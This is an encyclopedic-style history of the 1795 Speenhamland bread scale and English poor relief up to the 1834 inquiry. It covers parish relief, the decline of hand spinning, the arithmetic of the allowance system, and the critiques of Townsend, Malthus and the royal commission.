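# The Speenhamland controversy and income support during fast technological change

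## Parish relief and rural work in England before 1795

The Speenhamland system supported the incomes of poor working families in rural England. It is named after a place in Berkshire, a farming county west of London, where the county's magistrates met on 6 May 1795 and adopted a bread scale, a table giving the weekly income a family should have according to its size and the price of bread. When a family earned less than that, its parish made up the difference from a local tax. Many parishes in the south made such payments, with or without a scale, until Parliament overhauled the relief system in the Poor Law Amendment Act of 1834. Supporters of the Act argued that the payments had lowered wages, encouraged idleness and increased births. Historians and economists have since rejected much of that case, though they still disagree about whether labourers or their employers gained more. The debate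 keeps returning because governments still add to low earnings, and lately because some people expect AI to put many people out of work.

The Berkshire magistrates were patching a system almost two centuries old, which historians call the Old Poor Law.

### The parish and its poor

Parliament created the Old Poor Law with Acts of 1598 and 1601, after a century in which prices had risen much faster than wages and the Crown had closed the monasteries that once gave alms. The Acts made every parish, the smallest unit of local government, responsible for its own poor. Officers called overseers collected a property tax, the poor rate. According to George Boyer, an economic historian at Cornell University, they had to set able-bodied adults to work, place poor children in apprenticeships and give money to people too old or ill to earn.

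Occupiers of land and buildings paid the poor rate in proportion to the property's rental value. In a farming parish, they included farmers who hired labour, as well as shopkeepers, craftsmen and small family farmers who hired nobody. The ratepayers met in the vestry, which decided how much to spend and on whom. Boyer, writing for Econlib, notes that the labour-hiring farmers dominated most rural vestries. Magistrates, usually local gentlemen, settled disputes between the vestry and the poor.

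Parish relief was small in scale. Collinge and Falcini, in their *Introduction* to a book of essays on the Old Poor Law, describe East Hoathly in Sussex, which had 395 inhabitants in 1801. In the middle of the eighteenth century it paid regular pensions to six or eight people, most of them old or infirm, and occasionally helped other families with food, clothing, fuel or rent. East Hoathly spent £150 on its poor in the year to Easter 1776 and almost £372 in the year to Easter 1803, or 18 shillings and 10 pence (18s. 10d.) for each inhabitant (12 pence made a shilling, and 20 shillings made a pound). Prices rose steeply between those years, but the bill still grew this much in a parish that seems to have had no scheme for subsidising wages.

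The law of settlement determined which parish owed a person relief. Under an Act of 1662 a parish could remove a newcomer within forty days of arrival if its officers thought the person likely to need relief. People gained a settlement by birth, marriage, apprenticeship or more than a year's employment. A wife took her husband's settlement, so a widow could be removed to a parish she had never visited. Adam Smith thought these rules seriously hindered labourers from moving to find work, but Boyer reads the evidence as showing that parishes used the power selectively, against single women, older workers and men with large families. In 1795 Parliament barred parishes from removing anyone who had not applied for relief.

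Most relief went to people living at home, and contemporaries called it outdoor relief to distinguish it from a place in a workhouse. From 1723 parishes could refuse relief to anyone who would not enter a workhouse. Many parishes opened workhouses, but these often closed within a few years, and the great majority of paupers went on living at home.

Until about 1750, the people on parish relief were mainly old people, orphans and widows with young children. Able-bodied men got little beyond short-term help in sickness or unemployment. In the south and east, men's share of the people on relief rose from about a third in 1760 to nearly two-thirds in 1820.

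Parliament approved the new pattern in 1782 with *An Act for the better Relief and Employment of the Poor*, known as Gilbert's Act after its promoter, the MP and land agent Thomas Gilbert. Gilbert disliked workhouses that lodged every kind of pauper together, so Section 29 restricted the poorhouse to the old, the sick and the infirm, to orphans, and to children who had to go in with their mothers. Section 32 required a salaried officer, the guardian, to find nearby work for anyone "able and willing to work, but who cannot get Employment", and to provide food and lodging in the meantime. The guardian then collected the wages, spent them on the person's keep and made up "the Deficiency, if any" at the parish's expense. Anyone who refused the work faced one to three months' hard labour.

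English law thus provided for a narrow public supplement to a labourer's earnings thirteen years before Speenhamland. Section 32 of Gilbert's Act covered unemployed people for whom the guardian had found work, but not a man in steady work whose wage would not feed his children. The Act also applied only where two-thirds of the ratepayers, counted by both number and property value, voted to adopt it. Shave, in *The welfare of the vulnerable in the late 18th and early 19th centuries*, reports official counts from 1844 of 1,000 and 1,075 adopting parishes, from which another historian calculated a share of about one parish in sixteen. She suspects that the true number was higher, because Parliament collected the returns a decade after the 1834 Act, when some of Gilbert's unions may already have broken up, and because a parish could follow the principles of Gilbert's Act without voting on it.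 Boyer gives Gilbert's Act a modest role because, in his view, it largely made respectable what many parishes had been doing since the 1750s.

### How a labouring family got through the year

A labourer's wage was the largest part of his household's income but seldom all of it. In February 1831 a witness told a House of Lords committee that the usual day wage in one parish was 10s. a week, and that men threshing wheat at piece rates earned 15s. (British History Online, *Appendix*). At 10s. a week, a man who worked all fifty-two weeks would earn £26 a year. A generation earlier, money wages were generally lower and many men did not have work all year.

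Farm work was seasonal. The harvest employed women and children as well as men and paid better than ordinary day labour. In winter a grain farm needed far fewer workers, mostly to beat the grain from the ear, a job that threshing machines later took over.

Women and children filled much of the gap by spinning. They worked at home on a wheel, twisting wool, flax or cotton into yarn for a merchant who supplied the fibre and paid them by the amount they spun. Spinners often stopped at harvest and spun more in winter, according to a 2018 article for the British Academy by the economic historians Humphries and Schneider. The pay was poor. *Spinning the Industrial Revolution*, Schneider's summary of research with Humphries, calls it "modest but valuable" to the household and adds that it did not rise during the eighteenth century, partly because the merchants could act together to hold it down.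 In some districts women made lace or plaited straw instead.

Families with rights to common land could also use it to graze an animal, gather fuel and perhaps grow food. William Cunningham's *The Industrial Revolution*, an older standard history, describes rural labourers eking out their wages with both the commons and their families' manufacturing work. Families could also turn to shop credit, the pawnbroker, loans from relatives and local charity. Historians call this mix of sources an "economy of makeshifts", and for most of the century parish relief was one of several.

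Few people in authority had looked closely at these household accounts. According to the HET Website, a reference site on the history of economics, Parliament asked in the 1780s for returns of what parishes collected and spent on the poor, but did not ask how the poor lived. To find out, David Davies, rector of Barkham in Berkshire, drew up the budgets of poor families in his own parish and gathered others from elsewhere in England through friends.

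### Wages, grain and commons

In the south nearly every part of this income came under pressure in the second half of the century. Boyer cites county figures in which the real wages of farm day labourers (what their pay would buy) fell by an average of 19 per cent across fifteen southern grain counties between 1767–70 and 1795. In a separate series drawn from individual farms, real wages in the south-east fell by 13 per cent between the 1770s and the first decade of the 1800s. The two series use different records and cover different dates, so their rough agreement is reassuring. In the north and midlands real farm wages held steady until about 1810 and then rose sharply, which helps explain why the argument over allowances was mainly about the south.

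These figures are for a day's pay, and the number of paid days was also falling. As grain prices rose, southern farmers planted more of their land with corn. Livestock need tending all year, but corn needs many workers for a few weeks and few for months afterwards. More labourers therefore had no work between autumn and spring.

Historians disagree more about the loss of the commons. Enclosure turned open fields and shared land into private farms, often by Act of Parliament. J. L. and Barbara Hammond argued in 1911 that it impoverished labourers on a large scale, and Jane Humphries later made a related case. Newer research has found that only a small share of farm labourers held common rights, and that the south-east had little open common left by 1750. Boyer concludes that the older accounts probably overstated the damage, but accepts that enclosure must have hurt the families that had such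 rights. On that reading, enclosure explains distress in particular villages better than it explains the decline of the whole region.

### The end of hand spinning

The loss of spinning had a much wider effect than enclosure. Joyce Burnette, an economic historian at Wabash College, notes that a handloom weaver could need yarn from as many as ten spinners, and that most textile workers were women because men did not spin. Machines changed this within two generations. They were powered by hand at first, by water from about 1770, and later by steam. Cotton spinning was mechanised first because cotton was the easiest fibre to work by machine, and wool and flax followed. By 1830 a spinner's output had risen more than a hundredfold since 1760.

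*A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology* summarises Schneider's 2026 article in *Past and Present*, the first systematic attempt to measure what happened to the women who spun by hand. He estimates that about 700,000 people, or 8 per cent of the British population, were hand spinners around 1770. Craig Muldrew, whose earlier work opened up the subject, had put the share in England nearer 10 per cent. An earlier version of Schneider's study, *Technological unemployment in the British industrial revolution* (2023), estimates that spinning employed up to a fifth of all women and children. On any of these estimates, spinning was probably the largest occupation outside farming.

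No government counted the unemployed in this period, so Schneider used more than 200 written sources that mention what work women could get in particular places, relying mainly on three. Around 1770 the agricultural writer Arthur Young published accounts of three tours of England, with reports from his correspondents. Women could find work almost everywhere, and spinning went on in more than half of the places for which Young gave information. In 1797 Frederic Eden published a three-volume survey of the poor. It covers fewer places, and women's work was scarce or seasonal in only a handful of them. The third source dates from the early 1830s, when the royal commission that prepared the 1834 Act sent questions to parishes across the country.

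Of the 1,563 parishes that replied, 34 per cent reported little or irregular work for women, 19 per cent reported that the work was seasonal, and 14 per cent reported none. The first two groups overlap, so the shares cannot be added together. Schneider also matched places that Young had described with the same places in the commission's survey. Around 1770, one of them had little or irregular work for women, and spinning took place in more than 40 per cent. By the 1830s, none reported spinning, half had only little or irregular work for women, and in more than a fifth the work was seasonal.

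The factories did not hire these women in anything like the same numbers. In the 1851 census, jobs directly created by the new machines employed less than 1 per cent of the population, and men and boys held more than half of them. Schneider infers that roughly 7.5 per cent of the population had to find some other occupation. Humphries and Schneider point out that factory pay in the 1790s was about twice the long-run average for hand spinning, but the early mills stood beside the rivers of the Peak District and Lancashire, too far for a labourer's wife in the southern grain counties to walk. Her family now depended on her husband's wage, which had not yet risen enough to support them, and such households often turned to the parish.

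The lack of unemployment statistics limits all of this evidence. The sources record whether a place had work for women, but not how many women wanted it, how long each went without, or how many displaced spinners found other work, as Schneider accepts some surely did. Humphries and Schneider also note that arable farms needed less labour by the 1830s, so some of the parishes short of women's work would have been short of it even if spinning had survived. However, a number of parishes mentioned the loss of spinning to the commission without being prompted. The study makes a strong case that mechanisation took away a very large source of income and that nothing comparable replaced it for decades. Many economists, including Joel Mokyr, have doubted that technology ever did such lasting harm to employment. Schneider calls the episode atypical in both the share of the workforce that spun and the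 speed of mechanisation.

Most of the places in Eden's survey still had work for women two years after the magistrates met at Speenhamland, so the disappearance of spinning cannot by itself account for the first bread scales. Pay may have fallen before the work disappeared. Cunningham, in *The Industrial Revolution*, quotes a 1793 report from Huntingdonshire that women and children could have constant employment at spinning, but that it had become "a very indifferent means of employment". A survey of whether work existed would miss such a decline.

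Spinning work in Berkshire declined abruptly. According to Cunningham's *The Industrial Revolution*, it was plentiful and well paid at Reading in 1793, but over the next few years it became harder to get and paid much less, as wool ran short and the trade decayed. Bread was also expensive after a bad harvest. Cunningham suggests that the magistrates who met at the Pelican Inn in Speenhamland probably took the loss of spinning for a temporary slump, and thought they were supporting families until trade recovered.

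## How the bread scale and other allowances worked

### A meeting about wages

The meeting at the Pelican Inn began as an attempt to raise wages. On 14 April 1795 the Berkshire magistrates held their regular county court at Newbury, where Charles Dundas, an MP for the county, described labourers on a shilling a day who needed parish relief to feed their families. He reminded the court of its old powers over wages. An Act of Elizabeth I's reign empowered magistrates to set farm wages every year, and an Act of James I's reign added penalties for employers who paid less. Magistrates had rarely used these powers in the eighteenth century, but the court nevertheless called the meeting for 6 May. *The Village Labourer* (Hammond and Hammond, 1911) reprints the advertisement, in which the magistrates proposed to "limit, direct, and appoint the wages of day labourers".

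Britain's war with France, which began in 1793, made grain harder to import and raised bread prices further after the bad harvests. Food riots broke out in the spring of 1795, with women prominent among the rioters. According to *From Public Charity to Putting the Poor to Work* (Rodriguez, 2014), the magistrates wanted to prevent hunger and keep the riots from turning political.

Eighteen men attended on 6 May, seven of them clergymen, with Dundas in the chair. They agreed unanimously that the poor needed more help than they were getting, but decided it was "not expedient" to fix wages by law. Instead they urged farmers to raise pay in line with prices, which few did, and promised to give relief in their own districts according to a common scale.

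No account of the discussion at Speenhamland survives. Frederic Eden, whose survey of the poor appeared two years later, set out the rejected argument for tying wages to the price of bread, which was that a labourer would have regarded such a wage "as his right, and not as charity". On the day of the Speenhamland meeting, a meeting at Basingstoke, in neighbouring Hampshire, called for wages tied to the price of bread and did not mention parish relief.

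Historians therefore have to infer why the Berkshire magistrates preferred relief. Hammond and Hammond argue that landowners and farmers feared that wages, once raised, would stay high when bread got cheaper. One of Arthur Young's correspondents thought it "more prudent" to sell the poor cheap corn than to raise their pay, and a later account of Warwickshire and Worcestershire gives the same fear as a reason for the scales there. This evidence comes from other counties, so it shows that the fear was common among such men but doesn't prove that the Berkshire magistrates shared it.

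A scale also let relief vary with the number of people a labourer had to feed, whereas a bachelor and a father of five earned the same day wage. David Davies, the Barkham rector who had collected labourers' budgets, proposed a legal minimum wage that would keep a family of five, with help from the poor rate for larger families whose children could not earn.

### The bills of 1795 and 1796

Some labourers themselves asked for a regulated wage. On 5 November 1795, day labourers from three Norfolk parishes met in Heacham church and resolved that selling them flour below the market price, at the parish's expense, was "an indecent insult". They wanted Parliament to tie wages to the price of wheat. A day's pay would start at 1s. 2d. when wheat cost £14 a last, a bulk measure of grain, and rise by 2d. for every further £2. They hoped to gather support across the county, but there is no further trace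 of the plan. Hammond and Hammond suspect that the laws against large meetings that Parliament was passing that month ended it.

Later in November Samuel Whitbread, an opposition MP, asked the Commons for leave to bring in a minimum wage bill. The bill would have let magistrates set a minimum rate for farm labourers, and an employer who paid less would have faced a fine and, in the last resort, prison. It did not cover piecework, or men whose employers fed them. Workers too young, old or infirm to do a labourer's ordinary work could still agree a lower wage. This partly met a common objection, which Cunningham records in *The Industrial Revolution*, that a legal minimum would leave inefficient men without work.

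William Pitt, the prime minister, attacked Whitbread's minimum wage bill on 12 February 1796. He argued that the market should settle wages, that Whitbread had exaggerated the labourers' hardship, and that the bill would encourage idleness. Fukagai points out in *Minimum Wage Regulation Bill and the Political Arithmetic, 1795-1796* that the two men disagreed about conditions in the countryside even though both cited Richard Price, who had estimated that real wages had fallen over the century. The Commons rejected the bill without a formal vote.

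John Howlett, vicar of Dunmow in Essex, answered Pitt in a pamphlet. He argued that Parliament had passed laws to stop workmen from combining to raise their pay, while employers could hold pay down together without any written agreement. On this view, a legal minimum wage would have offset the advantage that the law already gave employers. Whitbread proposed a minimum wage again in 1800 and was again defeated.

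A calculation from 1805 shows why tying the whole wage to the price of bread alarmed employers. Sir Thomas Bernard, a philanthropist who opposed the idea, started from 1780, when a labourer earned 9s. a week and a quartern loaf, half the size of a gallon loaf, cost 6d. In 1800 the loaf cost 1s. 9d., so a wage that kept pace would have been £1 11s. 6d. a week, three and a half times as much, for single men as well as fathers.

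Pitt had promised to reform relief instead, and he introduced a bill in December 1796. It would have given a poor man with more than two children unable to support themselves a weekly allowance for each child beyond the second. Parishes would have opened workshops, called Schools of Industry, for children and unemployed adults. A man unable to earn the usual wage could have agreed to work for less, and the parish would have made up the difference. Hammond and Hammond find it surprising that Pitt, after condemning Whitbread's interference with wages, proposed to pay part of them from the poor rate. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham criticised the bill, magistrates and ratepayers objected to it, and Pitt abandoned it in 1797.

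Parliament never enacted a bread scale, though a 1796 Act let poor people apply directly to a magistrate and receive relief without entering a workhouse. Each scale depended on local magistrates' power to order relief, so magistrates in one district could adopt a scale that those in the next ignored.

### The arithmetic of the scale

The Berkshire magistrates based their scale on the gallon loaf, which weighed 8 lb. 11 oz. (3.9 kg). When the loaf cost 1s., a man was to have 3s. a week for himself and 1s. 6d. each for his wife and children. For every penny that the loaf rose above 1s., they added 3d. for the man and 1d. for each dependant. At 1s. 4d., the man therefore had 4s. and each dependant 1s. 10d.

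A short formula expresses the rule. Let *p* be the price of the loaf in pence and *n* the number of dependants. The guaranteed weekly income in pence, *G*, is:

G = 3p + n(p + 6)

If the family earned *w*, the parish paid G − w when *w* was below *G*, and nothing otherwise.

For a labourer with a wife and three children, *n* is 4. The shilling a day that Dundas complained of came to 6s. for a six-day week. The table compares that wage with one of 8s.

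| Price of the gallon loaf | Guaranteed income | Parish payment on a 6s. wage | Parish payment on an 8s. wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1s. | 9s. | 3s. | 1s. |
| 1s. 4d. | 11s. 4d. | 5s. 4d. | 3s. 4d. |

The family had the same total income whatever the man earned. If his employer cut his pay from 8s. to 6s., the parish made up the 2s. If he moved to a farm that paid 2s. more, his parish payment fell by 2s. Economists would call this a 100 per cent taper. It may have given farmers a reason to cut wages and labourers a reason to work less, though the behaviour of both groups also depended on many other things.

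Wives' and children's earnings counted too. Under the magistrates' resolution, a man's 3s. could come from "his own or his family's labour" or from the poor rate. If the labourer's wife earned 1s. by spinning, the parish paid 1s. less. With bread at 1s. 4d., extra work left the family in the example no better off until they earned more than 11s. 4d. between them.

The scale did little for people without children. A single man earning 6s. a week qualified only when the gallon loaf rose above 2s., and a childless couple on the same wage only when it rose above 1s. 4½d. With the loaf at 1s., a couple with one child were entitled to exactly 6s., so the parish began to pay only when they had a second child. That child and each one after it added 1s. 6d. a week to the family's income.

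Hammond and Hammond describe the scale as three gallon loaves a week for a man and one and a half for each dependant. This is exact only when the loaf costs 1s. The man's allowance kept pace with the price of bread, but each dependant's rose by only a penny for every penny added to the loaf, which was too little to keep buying one and a half loaves. The guaranteed income of a family of five bought nine loaves at 1s. but only eight and a half at 1s. 4d. The income table in The Peel Web's *The Speenhamland System 1795* gives families 3d. less than the written rule when the loaf costs 1s. 5d. or 1s. 6d.

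The resolution promised relief only to "poor and industrious" men who satisfied the magistrates that they were trying to support themselves. This was narrower than Rodriguez's reading of the scale as a right to relief that took no account of the person claiming it. An unemployed man could qualify, as Boyer notes, but the local officers who decided whether he was trying to support himself usually knew him.

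Oxfordshire guaranteed incomes before Berkshire did. In January 1795 its magistrates set minimum weekly incomes of 6s. for a couple and 7s. for a couple with one or two small children, plus 1s. for each further child, with rent on top. These sums did not change with the price of bread. Hammond and Hammond think that the Berkshire table spread because other magistrates found it easiest to adopt an existing one. Bedfordshire Archives' *Table showing what should be the weekly income of the industrious poor* is a surviving copy dated 6 May 1795.

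Later scales could be much less generous. In 1821 magistrates at Cambridge set the income of a couple with three children at the price of 11 quartern loaves, and in 1829 they raised it to 13. The Speenhamland scale had allowed the same family the equivalent of 18 when a gallon loaf cost 1s. The 1829 scale used fine bread, which was more expensive than the Berkshire loaf, so the real gap was somewhat smaller than the difference in loaves. Boyer finds that magistrates typically introduced scales when food was expensive and withdrew them when prices fell, so the Cambridge scales of the 1820s look like exceptions.

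### Other kinds of relief

Parishes helped working people in many other ways. *In the Shadow of Speenhamland* (Block and Somers, 2003) lists eight forms of relief from 1795 to 1834, and the royal commission's *Poor Law Commissioners' Report of 1834* (Senior and Chadwick) divides money payments to the able-bodied into five types.

The child allowance was common in the rural south and east. According to Boyer, the typical parish paid a small weekly sum to labourers with four or more children under 10 or 12. Some parishes also paid smaller families. Pulborough in Sussex allowed 1s. a week for the third child, though its officers kept the money to pay the family's rent.

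Many grain-growing parishes also supported labourers who had no work in winter, with payments that often varied by family size. Some paid a reduced sum on condition that the man looked after himself. At Alverston in Warwickshire, young men received 2s. 6d. or 3s. a week on these terms, and the overseer said they preferred this to a larger sum that required work. Other parishes made men spend part of the day in a gravel pit or answer several roll-calls, so that they could not earn elsewhere or enjoy their free time. Parishes also ran public works, such as road building, sometimes under private contractors.

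Under the roundsman system, the parish sent unemployed men from one employer to the next and paid part of their wage. Eden recorded several versions in 1795. At Maids Morton in Buckinghamshire the employer paid a man 6d. a day and the parish added 6d. or 9d., so public money covered at least half of his pay. At Kibworth-Beauchamp in Leicestershire the employer provided food and 6d., and the parish added 4d. At Winslow in Buckinghamshire up to 40 people were on the rounds in some winters, and the parish paid them in full unless a householder chose to employ them. Children of about ten went on the rounds there too.

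Victorian Web describes how the labour rate worked under an Act of 1832. A parish multiplied the number of its able-bodied labourers by its estimate of what their work was worth, and divided the total among employers according to their acreage or the value of their property. An employer who hired less than this share had to pay the difference into the poor rate. The scheme needed the magistrates' approval and three-quarters of the parish vote, in which larger property owners had more votes.

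Parishes also helped in kind. They sold flour below the market price, and the Speenhamland meeting advised overseers to sell fuel at a loss and to grow potatoes, giving the workers a quarter of the crop. Many parishes paid rents. West Grinstead in Sussex, with 1,292 inhabitants, spent more than £267 on rent in one year. Some relief went to people living elsewhere, who could write to their parish of settlement for money if they fell into difficulty. The overseers had reason to send it, because otherwise the whole family might come home and need more.

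A change in a labourer's wage affected these payments very differently. The table shows what would have happened to each if his wage had risen by 1s. a week.

| Form of relief | Change in the parish payment |
|---|---|
| Bread scale | It fell by 1s., until earnings reached the guaranteed income |
| Child allowance | None, where the sum depended only on family size |
| Winter unemployment pay | None for men still out of work, since it ended when they found a job |
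| Roundsman system | It depended on the bargain between parish and employer |
| Labour rate | None, because the employer paid the wage |
| Public works | The parish itself paid the wage, so it spent 1s. more |
| Cheap flour | None, while the family could still buy at the lower price |

An argument about one form of allowance may therefore not hold for another. Under a bread scale, a farmer who cut wages could rely on the parish to make up the loss, but not where the parish paid a fixed sum for the fourth child. Block and Somers complain that writers group most of these methods together as "the allowance system" and then expect them all to have the same effects.

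The grouping also distorts the evidence about behaviour. An employer at Thorney Abbey in Cambridgeshire told the royal commission that men hired under the labour rate did little work and dared him to do it himself. Block and Somers note that many such complaints concerned roundsmen and others on work created to occupy them. The complaints may well be accurate, but they are little evidence of how a man behaved in an ordinary job when his family received a supplement.

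The word "allowance" had no settled meaning even in 1834. Some people used it for any relief to a person in private employment, and others only for relief given on account of children. Senior and Chadwick chose the wider meaning, so they grouped a parish that occasionally bought a labourer a pair of shoes with one that followed a full bread scale. Historians cannot fully clear up the confusion from parish accounts, because they know the total spending of about 15,000 parishes in selected years between 1802 and 1834, but not how most of them divided the money between pensions for the old, winter pay and supplements to wages.

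## The case against allowances and the making of the 1834 Act

### Townsend's island

The main arguments against allowances are older than the Speenhamland scale. In 1786 the clergyman Joseph Townsend attacked all compulsory relief in *A Dissertation on the Poor Laws*, objecting above all to its certainty. He argued that people work because they hope to gain by it and fear what will happen if they stop. He thought parishes weakened the hope by taxing careful people to feed careless ones, and removed the fear by promising that nobody would go hungry.

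Townsend thought that pride and ambition might move the upper ranks, but that "it is only hunger which can spur and goad" the poor to labour. He argued that when magistrates ordered a man to work, they caused trouble and ill will and the man worked badly, whereas hunger was a constant pressure that no officer had to enforce. Hunger would also restore the authority of masters, who complained that a servant they dismissed could fall back on the parish. Townsend thought it a law of nature that the poor should be somewhat improvident, so that there would always be people to do the worst jobs.

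Townsend illustrated the limits of relief with a story about the Pacific island of Juan Fernandez. A sailor left a pair of goats there, and they multiplied until food ran short and the weakest died. After that their numbers rose and fell with the pasture. The Spaniards then put two greyhounds ashore to stop English privateers from living off the goats. The dogs multiplied too, but many goats escaped to the rocks, and only the strongest and most active dogs caught enough to eat. Townsend concluded that food regulates human numbers in the same way. He argued that a parish that fed the idle divided the same stock of food among more people, and that more of them would eventually die of want.

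This argument assumes a fixed food supply. Townsend accepted that better farming could push the limit back for ages, and he proposed a tax on farm horses to make farmers return to oxen, which people could eat. His evidence from England was also weaker than he supposed. The poor rate had been doubling every seven or fourteen years in some parishes, and he ruled out expensive bread as the cause because wheat had cost no more over the long run than in the previous century. But by his own figures, wheat rose from an average of 5s. a bushel in the first sixty years of the eighteenth century to 6s. 6d. in the twenty years to 1782. He also saw that the parishes with the most distress spent the most on relief, and concluded that relief caused the distress, but parishes where more people lost their work would also have spent more.

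Townsend wanted to fix the sum that each parish could raise for relief and cut it by nine-tenths over nine years, though he would have preferred to abolish compulsory relief. Private charity and friendly societies would replace the lost relief. Members of friendly societies paid in while they earned and drew money when they were ill. Townsend would have refused parish relief to anyone who did not belong to one. An unmarried man would have paid in a quarter of his wages, and a father of four no more than a thirtieth.

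Townsend opposed workhouses. The poor cost between £5 and £12 a year each under public management, compared with about £4 in their own cottages, and he thought the threat of confinement frightened away decent people more than shameless ones. The reformers of 1834 adopted much of his account of hunger and work, but they chose the workhouse as their remedy.

### Malthus, Ricardo and abolition

Block and Somers find that the economist Thomas Malthus reasoned along the same lines as Townsend in the first edition of his *Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798), though he did not mention Townsend there. Malthus started from two assumptions, that people need food and that sexual desire will stay about as strong as it is. He concluded that population would always tend to outgrow the food supply. Malthus opposed birth control, so he wanted the poor to put off marriage until they could support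 a family.

Malthus thought parish relief undermined this restraint. In 1798 he wrote, in a passage Boyer quotes on Econlib, that the poor laws "diminish both the power and the will to save". A labourer who could count on the parish had less reason to save for illness or old age. In the 1826 edition he called child allowances "a direct, constant, and systematical encouragement to marriage", because they relieved a man of the cost of children he could not support. He concluded that the poor laws "create the poor which they maintain". Malthus gave the subject two consecutive chapters in the 1807 edition and kept adding to it.

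Malthus based his claim about marriage on incentives. He knew that an allowance made an early marriage cheaper, but not how many couples married earlier because of it. Economic historians have since tested the claim against parish records.

Malthus proposed to end relief gradually by denying it to every child born after a fixed date. People already on relief would have kept it, and couples who married later would have known that their children could never claim it.

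The economist David Ricardo, a friend of Malthus, also wanted gradual abolition. In his *Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* he wrote that gravity was no more certain than the tendency of the poor laws to turn "wealth and power into misery and weakness". But his prediction assumed that the law guaranteed everyone who wanted support enough to live in tolerable comfort. Parishes never offered that. Overseers turned people away, and the bread scales covered little beyond food.

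Relief was nonetheless expensive when Ricardo was writing. Boyer reports that its cost rose from 1.0 per cent of national income in 1748–50 to a peak of 2.7 per cent in 1818–20, much more than any country on the Continent spent. This was a heavy local tax in the southern counties, but far from enough to consume the nation's wealth.

### The inquiry of 1832

Parliament tried smaller reforms before it considered a new system. In 1817 a House of Commons committee warned that the poor rate might eventually absorb all the profit of the property it taxed. Acts of 1818 and 1819 let parishes set up small managing committees and hire salaried assistant overseers, and the second also restricted magistrates' power to order relief. Spending fell until the year to March 1824 and then began to rise again. The Peel Web dates much of the hostility to relief to the years 1815 to 1822, when corn prices were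 often low, most members of Parliament were southern landowners, and the 1821 census showed a growing rural population, which seemed to support Malthus.

The riots of 1830, when labourers across the south broke threshing machines and burned ricks, added fear for public order to the complaints about tax. In February 1832 the Whig government appointed a royal commission to investigate the poor laws. The bishop of London chaired it, and the other members included the bishop of Chester, the economist Nassau Senior and William Sturges Bourne, a former Home Secretary who had promoted the Acts of 1818 and 1819. Edwin Chadwick, then a little-known lawyer, began as an investigator and later became a full member.

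The commissioners sent a list of 53 questions to rural parishes and a different list to towns. They revised the rural questions after the first answers showed that some people had misunderstood them. They also recruited assistant commissioners to visit parishes. This work was unpaid, took months and was likely to make enemies, so few suitable people would do it. Some assistants had to cover districts meant for two, and nobody visited South Wales. According to the Peel Web, 26 investigators visited about 3,000 places.

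The commissioners valued the written answers most, but said that perhaps half of them were worthless. They printed them all because they did not want to take responsibility for choosing among them.

About one parish in ten replied. Historians' counts of the parishes in the printed rural answers range from 1,152 to 1,563, out of roughly 15,000. Parish officers, clergymen, magistrates and large farmers wrote most of the replies. *The 1832 Poor Law Commission's Answers to Rural Queries*, a study of Goudhurst in Kent, lists class bias first among the problems with the returns. Some neighbouring parishes also sent answers so similar that the respondents may have worked together, and some questions were ambiguous. The study mentions one unusual respondent, John Denson, who had only an elementary education. Many of his answers match those of his social superiors, but the account he gives with them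 often suggests a different conclusion.

Hardly anyone interviewed the people who received relief. The report contains many remarks by labourers, but usually as a farmer or an assistant commissioner remembered them. In Wiltshire, for example, the assistant commissioner Okeden wrote that labourers said openly, "We care not, the scale and pay-table are ours." Historians have only recently begun to use letters and petitions from the poor to learn how recipients saw relief.

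Senior and Chadwick, who wrote the report, defended this evidence. They accepted that any witness might be ignorant, forgetful or prejudiced, but argued that with thousands of witnesses such errors would tend to cancel out. Errors cancel out only when they run in different directions. When most of the witnesses pay the same tax, employ the same people and share the same opinions, adding witnesses only makes a shared mistake look more certain.

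The commissioners also reached their conclusions early. Few of the assistants' reports arrived before January 1833, yet the commissioners had outlined their own report by the start of that year's parliamentary session and planned to add references and any necessary qualifications later. In March 1833 the Poor Law Commission sent the Home Secretary a volume of extracts from the evidence, and the volume circulated widely. In the covering letter, the commissioners called the abuses "steadily and rapidly progressive", a phrase they repeated in the final report a year later. Each assistant commissioner had chosen his own extracts, but the commission's office prepared the index, and the commissioners later admitted that it contained expressions of opinion.

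Chadwick ended his contribution to the extracts with a plan for reform. He wanted a central authority to supervise poor relief, with paid officers to administer it, and he expected relief to cost less than half as much as before.

### How the report made its case

The report appeared in early 1834 and ran to about 360 pages. It argued that allowances harmed everyone involved, including the labourers, because what a man received no longer depended on what he did.

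They took one of their clearest examples from Coggeshall in Essex. A labourer there earned 8s. a week, or 10s. if he was good at piecework, and the local scale allowed a family with four children 11s. 6d. The parish therefore paid 1s. 6d. to the good labourer, 3s. 6d. to the poor one and the full 11s. 6d. to a man nobody would employ. All three families had the same income, as they would have had under the Berkshire scale. The sums are right wherever a parish applied a scale strictly, but they do not show how many men worked less as a result.

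Senior and Chadwick thought this mattered more on farms than in factories. A manufacturer could keep his workers under one roof, pay them by the piece and hire supervisors. A farmer had men scattered over many fields, paid few of them by results and had to trust them with animals and tools. If allowances made his men careless, he could do little about it. He would need more men to do the same work, so cheap labour would become expensive.

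To support this, they used answers to a question about whether labourers were better or worse workmen than before. Because they knew that older people tend to think the past was better, they compared parishes. Respondents in parishes the commissioners considered well managed said that labourers were as diligent as ever, while those in parishes with allowances complained of idleness and hostility. This was a sensible test, and better than collecting complaints. But the parishes that paid allowances had often lost spinning and had too little winter work. Long unemployment could have demoralised their labourers even without allowances, and the comparison cannot separate the two causes.

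Senior and Chadwick blamed employers as well as labourers. They wrote that employers liked the system because it let them dismiss men and take them back "according to their daily or even hourly want of them", and because ratepayers who hired few labourers had to cover part of the wages. Some respondents opposed a ban on allowances because farmers would then have to pay married men a full wage.

Many farmers rented their land, which gave them another reason to prefer relief to wages. A Sussex farmer named Ellman explained that valuers made a deduction for high poor rates when they set rents, but not for high wages. A tenant who paid low wages and high rates could therefore ask for a lower rent. Tenants also paid rates at intervals and could sometimes put them off, but they had to pay wages every week.

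The Poor Law Report of 1834 had to explain why farmers would support a system that supposedly ruined farming. It argued that the damage took time. While the older labourers kept their good habits, the farmer got their work cheaply. When a new generation grew up idle, a tenant could leave at the end of his lease or demand a lower rent, so most of the final loss fell on the landowner. This explanation is coherent, but it assumes that allowances made labourers less productive, which was the claim in dispute. If productivity did not fall, the same facts describe a lasting subsidy to large employers.

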